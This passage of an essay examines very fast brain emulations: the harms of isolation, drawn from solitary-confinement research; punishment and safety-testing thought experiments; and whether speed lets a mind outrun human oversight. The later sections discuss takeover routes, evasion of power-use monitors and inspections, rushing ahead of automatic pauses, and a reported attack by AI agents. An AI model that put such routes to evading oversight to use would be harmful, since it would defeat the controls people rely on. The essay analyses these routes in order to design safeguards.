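| One hour a month | about 730 |
| One hour a year | about 8,800 |

An emulation with a top speed of 1,000,000 times real time that wanted to average 1,000 could spend less than nine hours of each subjective year with ordinary people. Its friends would also have to be free. At k = 1,000, an emulation that saw a friend for an hour would finish the other 23 hours of its day in 83 seconds of outside time and be ready to meet again. If the friend can spare only an hour each outside day, the emulation has to pause between visits or wait more than two and a half subjective years for the next one.

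Other fast minds are a much better answer to isolation. Whoever can build one can probably build two or three, and if they run at the same k, they can talk normally at any speed the hardware allows. Critics reply that such a group would have little reason to care about people who take what seems to them like months to finish a sentence. The critics may be right, but they concede that the fast minds need not be lonely.

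### What solitary confinement does to people

The comparison with prison matters because prisons have isolated a great many people. *The Effects of Solitary Confinement on Prison Inmates* (Smith, 2006) reports that nineteenth-century researchers documented significant damage to prisoners, in a large literature that later generations mostly forgot. Most modern evidence supports the earlier findings.

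*Shedding Light on "the Hole"* (Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies covering 382,440 prisoners, about 23 per cent of whom had spent time in solitary confinement. It defined solitary confinement as isolation in a cell for most of the day, usually 22 to 24 hours. Every study compared isolated prisoners with others in the general prison population, to separate the effects of isolation from the ordinary effects of prison.

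The reviewers could combine symptom scores from five of the studies. Isolated prisoners scored 0.45 standard deviations worse than the comparison group. If scores follow a bell curve, the average isolated prisoner had worse symptoms than about two-thirds of that group. The differences were similar for low mood and anxiety (0.41), hostility (0.38) and psychotic symptoms such as disordered thinking (0.35).

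Isolated prisoners were 1.56 times as likely as other prisoners to harm themselves in one study, and 6.89 times as likely in another. The largest study, of 229,274 people, found that those who had been in solitary confinement were 1.78 times as likely to die by suicide within a year of release as those who had not. The reviewers could combine only two studies on deaths from all causes, and the increase was not statistically significant.

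Some of these differences probably existed before the isolation. Another review, *Association between Mental Illness and Disciplinary Confinement* (2024), found that prisoners with mental disorders were more likely to end up in disciplinary confinement. But many of the studies Luigi and colleagues reviewed accounted for earlier mental illness and still found harm. When Luigi and colleagues left out a study of only mentally ill prisoners, the overall difference rose to 0.51.

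The best-known contrary result comes from Colorado, where researchers working for the state's prison department followed prisoners for a year and reported little decline. Critics have attacked the study heavily. One problem is that both groups had been in disciplinary segregation before the first measurements, so the baseline scores came from people who were already isolated. Over the next three months, the comparison group lived in the general population while the others moved gradually into long-term segregation. Luigi and colleagues therefore used only those three months. Even here, the researchers recorded self-harm, or thoughts of it, in 20 per cent of the mentally ill prisoners in solitary (ten people) and 8 per cent of those outside (two people).

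These results support the critics' claim that isolation is dangerous, but not their prediction that everyone would go mad. The average effect is moderate, and the reviewers cite evidence that full psychotic disorders rarely develop in solitary. In a Canadian study that followed prisoners for up to two months, isolated and other prisoners both improved. In a Danish study that lasted up to three months, isolated prisoners stayed depressed and anxious while the others got better. The true effects may be worse than these studies suggest, because prisons sometimes move the people suffering most out of solitary, which removes them from the results.

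None of the research covers isolation nearly as long as a fast mind could experience. At k = 1,000,000, the mind would live through three months in eight seconds of real time. Even within the ordinary range, Luigi and colleagues couldn't determine how the harm grows with the length of isolation, because too few studies recorded that length. One small study found that prisoners who had spent longer in solitary were more hostile, which hints that the harm accumulates.

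### Alone by choice

Luigi and colleagues also excluded studies of prisoners who had volunteered for solitary confinement. An emulation that chose to work alone for a subjective year, and could stop at any time, would be in a different position from every prisoner in their review.

Some informal evidence comes from people who accept isolation. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* calls its time chamber a "super-supermax prison", but notes that scientists and astronauts compete for places in Antarctic bases and on the International Space Station, and that oil workers will spend weeks on a rig for good pay. These people all live in groups, can contact home and know roughly when they will leave. Their experience shows that people can tolerate confinement with others, which is more relevant to a team of fast minds than to one working alone.

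Prisoners in solitary also suffer from much besides the lack of company. They live in small, bare cells and have little access to education, exercise or medical treatment. Some staff abuse them, and Luigi and colleagues cite a suggestion that hostile staff may trouble prisoners as much as the isolation does. A fast mind working alone could have a pleasant house, a large library and a garden to walk in, so much of the harm in these studies might not apply to it.

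In other ways, a lone mind at k = 1,000,000 could be worse off than a prisoner. A prisoner sees a guard every day, even if they barely speak, and a letter from home takes as long to arrive for the prisoner as for the sender. The lone mind has no such contact. It is hard to say which difference matters more, since nobody has kept a person in comfort for decades with no one to talk to.

### Hanson's neighbours

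Hanson expects most emulations to live and work among others that run at the same speed. Employers would usually copy whole teams together, so an emulation would start a new job with colleagues it already knew. He also expects speed to become a mark of social class, with slower emulations ranking below faster ones. Ordinary humans would be retired and live on their investments.

Giving a fast mind a companion that runs at the same speed would take about twice the hardware. An employer in a hurry might prefer to use all of it to run one worker faster, and that worker would then need a way to stay sane in isolation.

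In Hanson's forecast, most emulations are temporary copies, which do a short task and are then deleted. Employers could use such copies as a cheaper way to prevent loneliness. A copy that works alone for one subjective day may remember having dinner with friends the night before, and won't have time to get lonely. Its employer could make a fresh copy for each day's work, so that no copy lives through a second day alone. People who think that deletion is death will find this terrible, while those who think of it as forgetting one day's work may find it acceptable.

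People also disagree about how much emulations would want to run at matching speeds. If changing speed is easy, they could spend most of their time running fast and slow down only to talk to someone far away. One reply is that computers would probably be specialised for particular speeds, but minds could move between machines. Matching a slower friend's speed would then be a little like travelling to see them.

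### Getting old at a thousand times the speed

Hanson expects emulations to do their best work at a subjective age of 50 or more. After that, they might work for decades or centuries before their minds became too inflexible to keep up with younger ones. An emulation of a 30-year-old running at k = 1,000 would turn 50 in about a week and finish another century of work about five weeks later. At k = 1,000,000, it would turn 50 in ten and a half minutes.

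Emulations might not become inflexible. In living people, the brain ages while habits and opinions build up, so it is hard to tell which makes old people set in their ways. An emulation's simulated cells need not age, so the problem would remain only if it comes from accumulated experience. Vinge's worry about the repeating tape loop is an extreme version of that possibility.

Minds that run at the same speed age together. If members of a group run at different speeds, the fastest may become set in its ways while its friends are still middle-aged. Restoring an earlier copy would bring back a more flexible mind. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes, so an old emulation could go back to being 50 whenever it liked. But it would not remember anyone it had met since that age, even a friend of sixty years.

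### The people left behind

Family relationships would suffer most, because the person left outside might not notice how much had changed. Suppose a mother runs at k = 1,000 and phones her six-year-old daughter every evening. The mother lives through 2.7 years between calls. By her daughter's seventh birthday, she has lived about a thousand years and may remember little of her own life before the scan.

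If an emulation runs 1,000 times faster than real time and its father takes six months to die, the illness lasts 500 years for the emulation. The emulation might be frantic for the first few years, but few people could stay that way for centuries.

Relationships would last much better at k = 10. A child's three-month school term would last two and a half years for an emulated parent, which is hard, but sailors, soldiers and migrant workers have been separated from their families for that long. The emulation could also speed up only for work and stay at normal speed during evenings and weekends. A nine-to-five job would then give it 80 hours of work each workday, and on those days it would age about four times as fast as its family.

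The mind could also be copied, so that one copy stayed with the family at normal speed while the other went to work at k = 1,000. The family would lose nobody, but the working copy would remember loving people who now lived with somebody else.

A group of fast minds could drift away from the outside world even if its members kept each other happy. At k = 1,000, they would live through a thousand years in one outside year. Most English speakers today can't read the English of a thousand years ago without training. The group's language might change more slowly, because the original speakers would still be alive and could keep reading outside books, but nothing similar would slow the changes in its jokes, manners and politics.

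### When someone else controls the speed

The discussion so far has assumed that the emulation has some say in how it lives, but whoever controls its computer can decide how fast it runs, whom it meets and whether it can complain.

The UN's minimum rules for the treatment of prisoners, known as the Mandela Rules, prohibit solitary confinement for more than 15 days in a row. Applying this limit to an emulation requires specifying whether the days are outside or subjective. Fifteen outside days are 41 subjective years at k = 1,000 and 41,000 at k = 1,000,000. Fifteen subjective days pass in 22 outside minutes at k = 1,000 and in 1.3 outside seconds at k = 1,000,000.

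Subjective days are the better measure of isolation, even for someone who shares Mogensen's doubts about whether subjective time counts morally. Isolation does much of its damage by changing a person's habits, memories and expectations, and these changes would depend on how much thinking the emulation had done. After 1.3 seconds alone at k = 1,000,000, it would have the mind of someone who had spent 15 days alone.

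A written rule might not protect an emulation from isolation. Herring (2020) reports in *The research is clear* that on a given day in 2019, an estimated 55,000 to 62,500 people in American state and federal prisons had spent the previous 15 days in solitary, often in a cell smaller than a parking space. Outsiders can count and visit these prisoners, and lawyers can sue on their behalf, but an emulation's isolation could be over before anyone outside knew about it.

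Much of this harm could be accidental. At k = 1,000, an engineer who leaves a lone emulation running from six on Friday evening until nine on Monday morning has left it alone for about seven years of its own time. Some people worry that relatives will keep an uploaded parent running out of duty and never check how the parent is. Others think it unlikely that anyone would go to so much trouble and then not try to talk to the parent, though old people in some care homes suffer similar neglect. Speed also makes it easier to neglect someone by mistake, because at k = 1,000 a son who visits every day comes only once every 2.7 years as the parent experiences it.

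Animals may face isolation before people do, if laboratories emulate them first. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for judging how to treat virtual animals, whose moral status is uncertain. One natural way to apply it is to treat an emulated animal as one should treat the real one. A mouse left alone overnight at k = 1,000 would spend more than a year and a half by itself, which is most of a mouse's life. If it would be wrong to do this to a living mouse, the principle gives a reason not to do it to an emulated one. The reason is stronger for an emulated person, who could also understand what was happening.

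### A thousand years before dinner

Isolation could also be deliberate. In the blog post *Enhanced punishment* (Roache, 2013), the philosopher Rebecca Roache asked how technology might make sentences more severe for people who had tortured and killed a child. One of her ideas was to upload the criminal's mind and run it a million times faster, so that it served a 1,000-year sentence in about eight and a half hours. A few more hours would allow several subjective centuries of rehabilitation. That same day, the criminal could return to the world or go into exile in a simulated one.

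Roache doubted that this would ever be feasible, because people may never settle whether an upload is the criminal or only a copy. If it is a copy, the state would be punishing someone who had existed for less than a day and who remembered the crime but had not committed it.

The post angered many readers. A writer in The New Atlantis accused her of giving detailed reasons for such punishments and only brief, practical reasons against them. In *The future of punishment*, she replied that she endorsed none of them and wanted people to examine the ethics before anyone built the technology. She also accepted that the first post was more emotional than her usual writing.

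One reader of the original post raised a stronger objection. States already know how to make prisoners suffer more, with whips, racks and starvation, and decent ones refuse because it is wrong. If they are right to refuse, new technology doesn't make it acceptable. Roache replied that some punishments might be more severe than today's harshest sentences without being inhumane, and that technology might make them possible. But a thousand years alone would not be one of them if 15 days is already too long. A thousand years in a simulated town with other convicts at the same speed is harder to judge. As Roache points out, many prisoners on death row ask for life in prison instead, so a longer sentence isn't always a worse one.

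The accelerated sentence would also fail to serve some of the ordinary purposes of prison. It would keep a dangerous person away from the public for only one working day. Nobody could visit, since a one-hour visit would last 114 subjective years for the prisoner. If new evidence proved the prisoner innocent the next morning, they would already have served the whole sentence.

A company might isolate an emulation to test whether it is safe. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine an emulation named Emma, whose makers watch her in a closed virtual world before selling her services. They deceive her into thinking that she has escaped, and erase her memory when she makes the wrong choice. To see whether her goals survive hardship, they put her through exclusion, betrayal and bereavement. This stage lasts about ten million subjective years and takes just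 under two outside years. If a single Emma lived through all of it, she would have to run over five million times faster than real time, well above the highest speeds that seem physically plausible. If a thousand copies split the time, each would need to run only about 5,000 times faster.

Bradley and Saad imagine an emulation named Emma, whose performance falls drastically if she runs for more than about a hundred subjective years, so her makers keep resetting her to an earlier state. The makers find that she does many office tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday. Bradley and Saad say her story is not a forecast of how a typical emulation would live. They use it to argue that ordinary safety methods could easily be gross mistreatment when applied to a being that can suffer, and they want developers to delay creating such beings until they can avoid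 mistreating them.

### A slow button, a pause button and a friend

The simplest safeguard would be to let the emulation control its own speed, so that it could slow down and phone someone if it was lonely. This would be of little use to an emulation that expected to lose its job if it slowed down, or to one too depressed to act. Its makers might also worry about what it could do if it were free to speed up, but they could limit how far it could speed up while always allowing it to slow down.

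When nobody is available, pausing is safer than slowing down. Software could pause the emulation automatically after 15 subjective days without contact, as it could after a failed input, because a human supervisor would be too slow at k = 1,000,000. But a paused emulation can't restart itself. If only the company can restart it, the company could also use the pause to make an inconvenient person disappear. Someone independent would need the power to restart it, perhaps with a deadline for doing so.

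Company would help most, but it is also the hardest thing to guarantee. The companion has to run at the same speed, which roughly doubles the cost, and has to want to be there. A chatbot would be cheaper, but an ordinary one would be too slow. Erdil estimated that language models produced 20 words per second in early 2024, so an emulation running at k = 1,000 would receive one word every 50 subjective seconds. Emma's case also shows that company doesn't protect an emulation if the people who control the computer choose the companions and tell them how to behave. An emulation would need at least one friend whom its owner could not replace, edit or switch off.

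Someone would also have to check that the safeguards worked. The computer could keep a tamper-proof record of the emulation's speed, its pauses and who it talked to, and an inspector could read that record afterwards. To step in before the emulation came to much harm or caused it, the inspector would have to run at a similar speed, and so would also need company.

Developers could start by asking a volunteer to spend one subjective day alone at k = 2, with a stop button and friends waiting at the end, then try a week, then a higher speed. This would begin to supply the information about length of isolation that the prison studies lack, from someone who had agreed to it and could quit.

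## Is speed alone a threat to everyone else?

An inspector working at ordinary speed would be too slow to protect a fast mind or stop one. At k = 1,000, an emulation has six weeks to plan while an engineer is at lunch for an hour. Some people think speed alone would make fast minds dangerous to everyone else.

Their argument needs three premises.

1. The mind can plan and act before people can respond.
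2. It wants something that would harm people, or doesn't care whether it harms them.
3. It has some means of acting, such as money, an internet connection, machines or people who do what it asks.

Speed alone doesn't make a mind a threat to everyone else. The mind must also want to do harm and have a way to act on the outside world. An emulation of a kind chemist, running a million times faster than real time on a computer with no outside connection, is no threat because it doesn't want to hurt anyone and couldn't if it did.

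Speed doesn't always supply the first premise either. Suppose a plan takes T hours of thought and W hours of waiting for the outside world, and people need R hours to notice the plan and stop it. The mind finishes first if

T/k + W < R.

A higher speedup k shortens only the time spent thinking. Suppose people need a day to respond. Breaking into a badly protected bank account might take 100 hours of thought and six minutes of computer time. An ordinary thief would need more than four days, while an emulation at k = 1,000 would finish in 12 minutes. But if the plan requires a factory that takes a year to build, no value of k would let the emulation finish before people respond.

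People also can't start responding until there is something to notice. A human criminal can plot in private for years, so speed adds little while a plan is still secret. It helps much more once people begin to respond. If a security team changes its defences every ten minutes, an emulation at k = 1,000 has nearly a week to think about each change.

### People as plants

A popular explanation of the danger starts with the fact that transistors switch about 10 million times faster than neurons fire. If digital minds ran faster than people by the same factor, they would live through 10 million years in one outside year, and people would look to them like plants or rocks. They might then take people apart for raw materials with as little regard as people show for weeds and insects. To help listeners imagine how slow people would seem, a speaker making this argument shows a slow-motion film of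 a railway platform on which almost nobody seems to move.

The speaker who devised this talk tried it on about 30 people, half of whom saw the film. Those who did spent longer coming up with their own ideas about what could go wrong. That makes the film a good teaching aid, but not evidence about fast minds.

The figure of 10 million is far too high for the reasons given earlier, but the film doesn't depend on it. The speaker describes the film as about 100 times slower than life, but a viewer worked out from the camera's frame rate that it is probably only 26 times slower. The people in it look nearly motionless at a speed-up that would be modest for an emulation.

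The comparison with plants is less convincing as an account of how a fast mind would behave. People clear forests because they want the land and the trees can't stop them. The slowness of trees isn't the reason, since people protect other trees that are just as slow. The comparison also leaves out that people run the power stations an emulation would depend on. Before getting rid of people, an emulation would first need machines to supply its electricity, cool its processors and replace its broken parts.

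Critics of the comparison point out that little besides thought would speed up. A drone's motors turn no faster when a faster mind controls them, and moving the drone 100 times as fast would take 10,000 times the kinetic energy. At a speedup of k = 10,000,000, a message to the far side of the Earth and back would take 15 subjective days. Running the whole mind faster would also produce more heat. People could also keep their plans secret by meeting in person and leaving their phones at home.

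These objections show that a fast mind couldn't do everything faster, but it might not need to. A general who had a week to consider each order would have a great advantage, even if the tanks on both sides drove at the same speed. At k = 100, people would have under four days to think for every year their opponent had, and being able to meet in private wouldn't make up for that.

A fast mind without a body could also hire people. In one scenario, it earns money from online jobs, bribes an official for a false identity, registers a company and recruits staff who never meet their boss. It can hold thousands of phone calls at once and check every sentence before it speaks. This route to power is more believable than the single irresistible message that the mind with the kilohertz computer hoped to write. But banks, officials and employees would work at human speed, and any of them might become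 suspicious.

The objection about heat also doesn't rule out fast reactions, because the whole mind needn't run fast to produce them. A fly has a tiny brain but reacts quickly enough to dodge a hand. An emulation at k = 1, or an ordinary programmer, could write a small program that reacts in a millionth of a second. Any worry about speed therefore applies to simple programs too.

### Whose computers?

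Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, connect the danger to computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their processors, but its arrival is more likely to destabilise world politics if processing time is easy to steal.

An emulation that stole computing power could use it to run faster or to make copies of itself, depending on where the computers were. The processors in one data centre are close enough together to run a single mind at high speed. Thousands of hijacked computers around the world are too far apart for that, but each one big enough to hold an emulation could run a copy. Poor security would therefore often make emulations more numerous without making them faster.

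Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively recommend open research and free software, because they see some reasons to expect that people can keep the computers secure. If the computers can't be secured, openness could make emulation more dangerous. The security researcher Joshua Saxe, interviewed in ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, argues that AI has so far favoured defenders, partly because it helps them fix software flaws in bulk. This is mildly encouraging, but the interview also discusses whether swarms of AI hackers might change the balance.

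They also conclude that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, since slower processors would make its effects more gradual. If the first emulation needed the world's best computer to reach k = 1, people might have years to write laws before anyone could afford k = 1,000. But this argument holds only if computing power is the last obstacle. If scanning and modelling take longer to solve, computers will keep improving until they are solved, and the first emulation might be fast from the start.

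Critics of emulation research have a different reason not to hurry. They argue that the research would be unsafe even if a finished emulation were fairly safe. Long before anyone could emulate a whole person, neuroscientists would learn how parts of the brain produce intelligence, and AI developers could use those discoveries to build powerful systems with no human conscience. Eckersley and Sandberg also think the order of the research matters, but they tentatively favour scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, so that there are more emulations at the start.

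### A beacon on the map

The Carboncopies Foundation, which supports research on brain emulation, is much less worried. Its article *Why Whole Brain Emulation isn't a threat to humanity* (Wong, 2024) says it is almost certain that no emulation will take over the world or destroy it. Wong argues that a hundred clones of someone who doesn't know calculus still wouldn't know it, and that a sped-up villain would probably get bored, because few people can stay angry for days, let alone centuries. A villain who stayed determined would "light up like a beacon" by buying suspicious amounts of hardware and using extraordinary amounts of power. The exception would be a villain inside one of the world's few giant data centres, but Wong says those are under constant watch.

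The point about boredom is weak because a dangerous plan needn't take centuries. At k = 1,000, two subjective years of work take less than 18 outside hours, and people often stay motivated for two years to finish a degree. Someone might also do harm without being angry, out of ambition, greed, or fear that their owner is about to delete them. The clones could each study a different subject.

Power use is a better safeguard for now, but it would weaken as hardware became more efficient. By the rough estimate given earlier, a human-scale simulation at k = 1,000 would use 2 gigawatts on hardware as inefficient as today's, and nobody could hide that. A computer as efficient as the brain would need only 20 kilowatts, about as much as three electric cars charging at home.

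A power meter also doesn't show what an emulation is thinking about. An emulation that works in a data centre for a legitimate employer already has permission to use the electricity. Even if someone checked its power use every half hour, an emulation running at k = 1,000 would have about three subjective weeks between checks.

### Would a decent person stay decent?

People who hope that emulations would be safer than other kinds of AI usually assume that the emulation of a good person would be good. That seems reasonable when the emulation starts running, but speed could then change the person's situation and soon the person as well.

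A fast mind that could act and cover its tracks before anyone looked might have something like the ring of invisibility in Plato's *Republic*. A shepherd finds the ring and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon, who tells the story, claims that anyone with such a ring would behave unjustly, because people are good only for fear of getting caught. He was surely too cynical, since many people behave well when nobody is watching, but few of them have ever been sure that nobody could stop them.

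Isolation is another risk, since it seems to make some prisoners more hostile. An emulation that spent decades alone, or only with other fast minds, might stop caring about ordinary people. It might instead come to care more about them, as some people do when far from home.

In the short run, speed could make a person behave better. Someone who is furious for ten minutes may say or do something they regret. At k = 1,000, those ten minutes pass in 0.6 seconds of outside time, so the emulation could calm down before anyone heard from it.

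The long run is more worrying. At k = 1,000, a background check made a month ago describes someone who has since lived another 82 years. When a human official becomes corrupt over twenty years, colleagues have some chance to notice and voters several chances to vote the official out, but an emulation could change as much in a week.

A flawed emulation might change in ways no human would. If programmers used machine learning to fill gaps in the brain model, the result might behave just like the original person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverge, so a short conversation wouldn't reveal the problem. Testers would have to run the emulation for subjective years, preferably among other people, and watch what it did with small amounts of power before giving it more. They would also have to treat it decently, since a person who learns their whole life was a test may have good reason to resent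 the testers.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Fast systems that are not very intelligent have caused harm in financial markets. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account of the best-known case.

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the US stock market, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This was dangerous because if other traders doubled the volume by passing contracts back and forth, the program would sell twice as fast, even if the price was collapsing.

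High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon tried to resell them. In one 14-second stretch, they traded over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. By 2:45, less than 1 per cent of the morning's buy orders remained. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points during the day, most of it within minutes. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60 per cent higher or lower than a few minutes earlier, and many of the orders came from ordinary investors.

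The exchange's computer then paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices steadied when it resumed, and by 3:08 they were almost back to where they had started.

The high-frequency traders didn't start the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every trade in these futures over four days and found that the traders' pattern didn't change during the fall. Together with the slower market makers, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the fund's 75,000. The selling program had a bad rule and $4.1 billion worth of contracts to sell, and speed left people little time to correct the mistake.

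One human trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, also seems to have contributed to the crash, though experts disagree about how much. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Sarao, who worked from his parents' house in London, with fraud and market manipulation. Just before the crash, he had placed about $200 million in orders that he intended to cancel, and his software changed or replaced them 19,000 times. Sarao thought at normal human speed, but he had a harmful aim, a trading account and a fast program.

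### Too quick for people to react

Most sudden price swings are much shorter. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues argue that markets behave differently at speeds where people can't intervene. An earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), reports 18,520 occasions between 2006 and 2011 when a share price moved at least ten times in the same direction, by more than 0.8 per cent in total, in under 1.5 seconds. By comparison, a chess grandmaster takes about 0.65 seconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate.

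Swings longer than a second followed the same statistical pattern as ordinary price movements, but shorter swings, which were much more common, did not. Johnson and colleagues explain this with a model in which N traders each look at the last m price movements and choose among 2^(m+1) possible strategies. Programs that have to react very quickly must be simple, so m is small and there are few strategies. Many programs then pick the same one and buy or sell together.

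With m = 3, there are 16 strategies. If 1,000 traders share them, the model gives typical swings of at least 144 units, compared with about 32 if the traders acted independently. Adding a few traders who follow the opposite strategies reduces the swings. If the model is right, the danger comes from many fast programs behaving alike, as a thousand copies of one emulation also could.

More recent data suggest another cause. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) reports 526 such swings in 100 heavily traded US shares in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Many of the 2021 swings happened on a single day, when traders were fighting over American Airlines shares. The gap between the best buying and selling prices usually widened before a swing began, and the biggest jumps tended to follow small amounts of trading. This suggests that prices jumped because there were too few orders,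 perhaps after traders cancelled theirs. People can cancel orders too, so if this explanation is right, it makes little difference who is trading.

Henrichs and colleagues didn't have the full list of orders, so they can't rule out that fast reactions caused some of the swings. Even if speed caused none of them, a person couldn't have stopped a swing that was over in a tenth of a second.

### Copies, goals and access

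Speed is also easier to undo than copying. If one emulation runs too fast, someone can slow down or switch off its computer. If it has been copied to other computers, people have to find every copy. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, and people have an independent 99 per cent chance of finding each one. Their chance of finding them all is 0.99^1,000, or less than one in 20,000. Copies can also act in many places at the same time.

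In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI needed a week after the attack ended to work out that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the company's report. The attack is evidence that large numbers of agents can be dangerous and that people can be slow to respond, but it doesn't show how an emulation would behave, because the agents' minds are not human-like.

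Goals matter more than speed or numbers, because a kind emulation could use its speed and its copies to help people. Fast minds could find a software flaw before criminals did, or prepare for an epidemic in its first hour. Their effect on safety could therefore depend on who gets them first. But copying someone with harmful goals would spread those goals. A thousand copies of one employee would also be less likely than a thousand different employees to include someone who would report a crime.

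Access limits what a mind can do, however fast it runs. An angry engineer with control of a power grid is more dangerous than an emulation that can only print answers on a screen. But speed can help a mind gain access. In each outside hour, an emulation with a weak internet connection could spend six subjective weeks looking for a flaw in someone's security, and one flaw might be enough. This is the best reason to worry about speed even when a fast mind seems to have little power.

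*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online material for a book on the dangers of AI, argues that a strong advantage in just one or two respects might be decisive. It gives the example of the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no better than those of the people they conquered. But the example does more to show the importance of access than of speed. Thinking faster could not have replaced the Spaniards' steel weapons, horses and many local allies, or the diseases they brought, to which the local people had no resistance.

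### Speed limits and pauses

A law could cap k for emulations, which would give people back some time to respond. With a cap of k = 10, the emulation would have ten hours to plan during the engineer's lunch hour instead of six weeks.

But the owner could use the spare hardware to run more copies. A better law might limit the number of copies multiplied by their speed, which is roughly the amount of computing power they use. Wong's point about electricity would help with enforcement. On known hardware, power use rises roughly with the same product, so an inspector could compare the electricity bill with the number of copies and the speed the owner declared. The limit would still be hard to maintain between rival countries or companies, because each would gain from secretly breaking it.

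Limits would do nothing about bad goals, and they would also slow down useful work. A medical team at k = 10 would take a hundred times as long to think through a problem as a team at k = 1,000, and patients might die in the meantime.

A pause is a more targeted safeguard, but it has to stop the mind itself. The table gives the subjective length of three delays that markets have used, for a mind that keeps thinking through them.

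| Delay in outside time | k = 10 | k = 1,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 microseconds | 0.0035 seconds | 0.35 seconds | 5 minutes 50 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 50 seconds | 1 hour 23 minutes | 58 days |
| 5 minutes | 50 minutes | 3.5 days | 9.5 years |

In a market, a pause stops trades while the traders keep thinking. If a fast emulation could also keep thinking during a pause, it would benefit far more than the people who ordered the pause. To help people catch up, the pause would have to stop the emulation itself. They could then study its records for a week while no time passed for the emulation.

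A person would often be too slow to order the pause. On 6 May 2010 nobody had to, because the exchange's software automatically stopped trading when a price was about to move beyond a set range. A computer running an emulation could similarly pause it when it tried to make a large payment, copy itself or open a new outside connection. But while software can easily check a single number such as a price, it could miss a harmful plan made up of many steps that may each look innocent. Another fast mind might understand those steps in time, but people would then have to trust that mind.

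Experience with markets suggests that the details of pauses and delays need care. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke. A new US exchange created the 350-microsecond delay in 2016 by sending orders through a 38-mile coil of cable, to reduce the advantage of the fastest traders. Johnson (2017), in *To slow, or not to slow?*, warned that nobody knew how this delay would affect the market as a whole. In one half-second he studied, late price reports arrived in batches, and trading programs apparently mistook each batch for a burst of new activity.

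After the 2010 crash, US exchanges began pausing trading for five minutes in any share whose price moved too quickly. *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) compared the 1,513 pauses on the NASDAQ exchange up to June 2014 with similar price movements from before the rule. The pauses tended to break runaway trends and helped traders find a stable price, but they made prices more volatile beforehand and for up to half an hour afterwards.

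Traders changed their behaviour when they expected a pause, and a fast mind might too. If an emulation with something to hide saw that it was close to triggering a pause, it could rush to finish before the pause began. Random pauses without warning would make this harder, but they would also interrupt harmless emulations.
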